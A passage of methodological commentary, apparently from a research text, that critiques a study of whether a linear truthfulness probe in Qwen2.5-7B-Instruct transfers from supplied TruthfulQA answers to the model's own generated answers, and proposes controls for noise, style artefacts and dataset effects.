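Lee, Seo and Lim give a real example of the bottom row. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with true and false answers supplied. They computed the class difference from the supplied answers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and applied it to answers the model generated. The class differences for supplied and generated answers had a cosine of −0.095, and the transferred AUROC was 0.477. A probe trained and tested on supplied answers reached 0.943. They conclude that the geometry does not carry over to generated answers.

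The small negative values do not indicate a reversal. With 447 factual and 370 hallucinated examples, 0.477 is only about one standard error below chance. The cosine of −0.095 could also be due to chance, because cosines of that size are common if most of the noise lies in about 100 dimensions. If the noise were spread evenly over all 3,584 of the model's dimensions, a typical cosine would be much smaller, about 0.017 in magnitude.

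The score of 0.943 comes from the training context, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy was lost in transfer. Measuring that loss requires a comparison with the native probe for generated answers, which might also fail. If the native probe scored well, the next check would be the split-half cosine among generated answers. A high value would rule out noise as the reason for the low cosine between the two contexts.

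Two explanations would remain even then. The supplied answers may differ in style, so the first probe may have learned how people write false answers. Training a text encoder on the supplied answers and testing it on the generated ones would help check this. The same label may also correspond to different internal states in the two datasets, as with the truth probes trained on given statements and on a model's own answers. To test this, one could separate the generated errors on questions the model can otherwise answer correctly from the other generated errors.

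Lee, Seo and Lim also found an average cosine of only about 0.12 between their three hallucination datasets, which they attribute to different kinds of hallucination rather than to artefacts. Removing the class difference lowered detection to chance, but this would happen for any linear signal, including an artefact. The pattern was the same in three models, but all three were given the same texts, so an artefact in the texts could affect them all. The steering result is more relevant, because pushing along the direction made the model's TruthfulQA answers less truthful and removing it made them more truthful. But the direction and the test came from the same dataset, so a feature specific to its false answers could have the same effect. A more informative test would compare probes from different teams' datasets for the same kind of error with probes from one team's datasets for different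 kinds of error. If only the first group had high cosines and transferred well, the kind of hallucination would be the better explanation.
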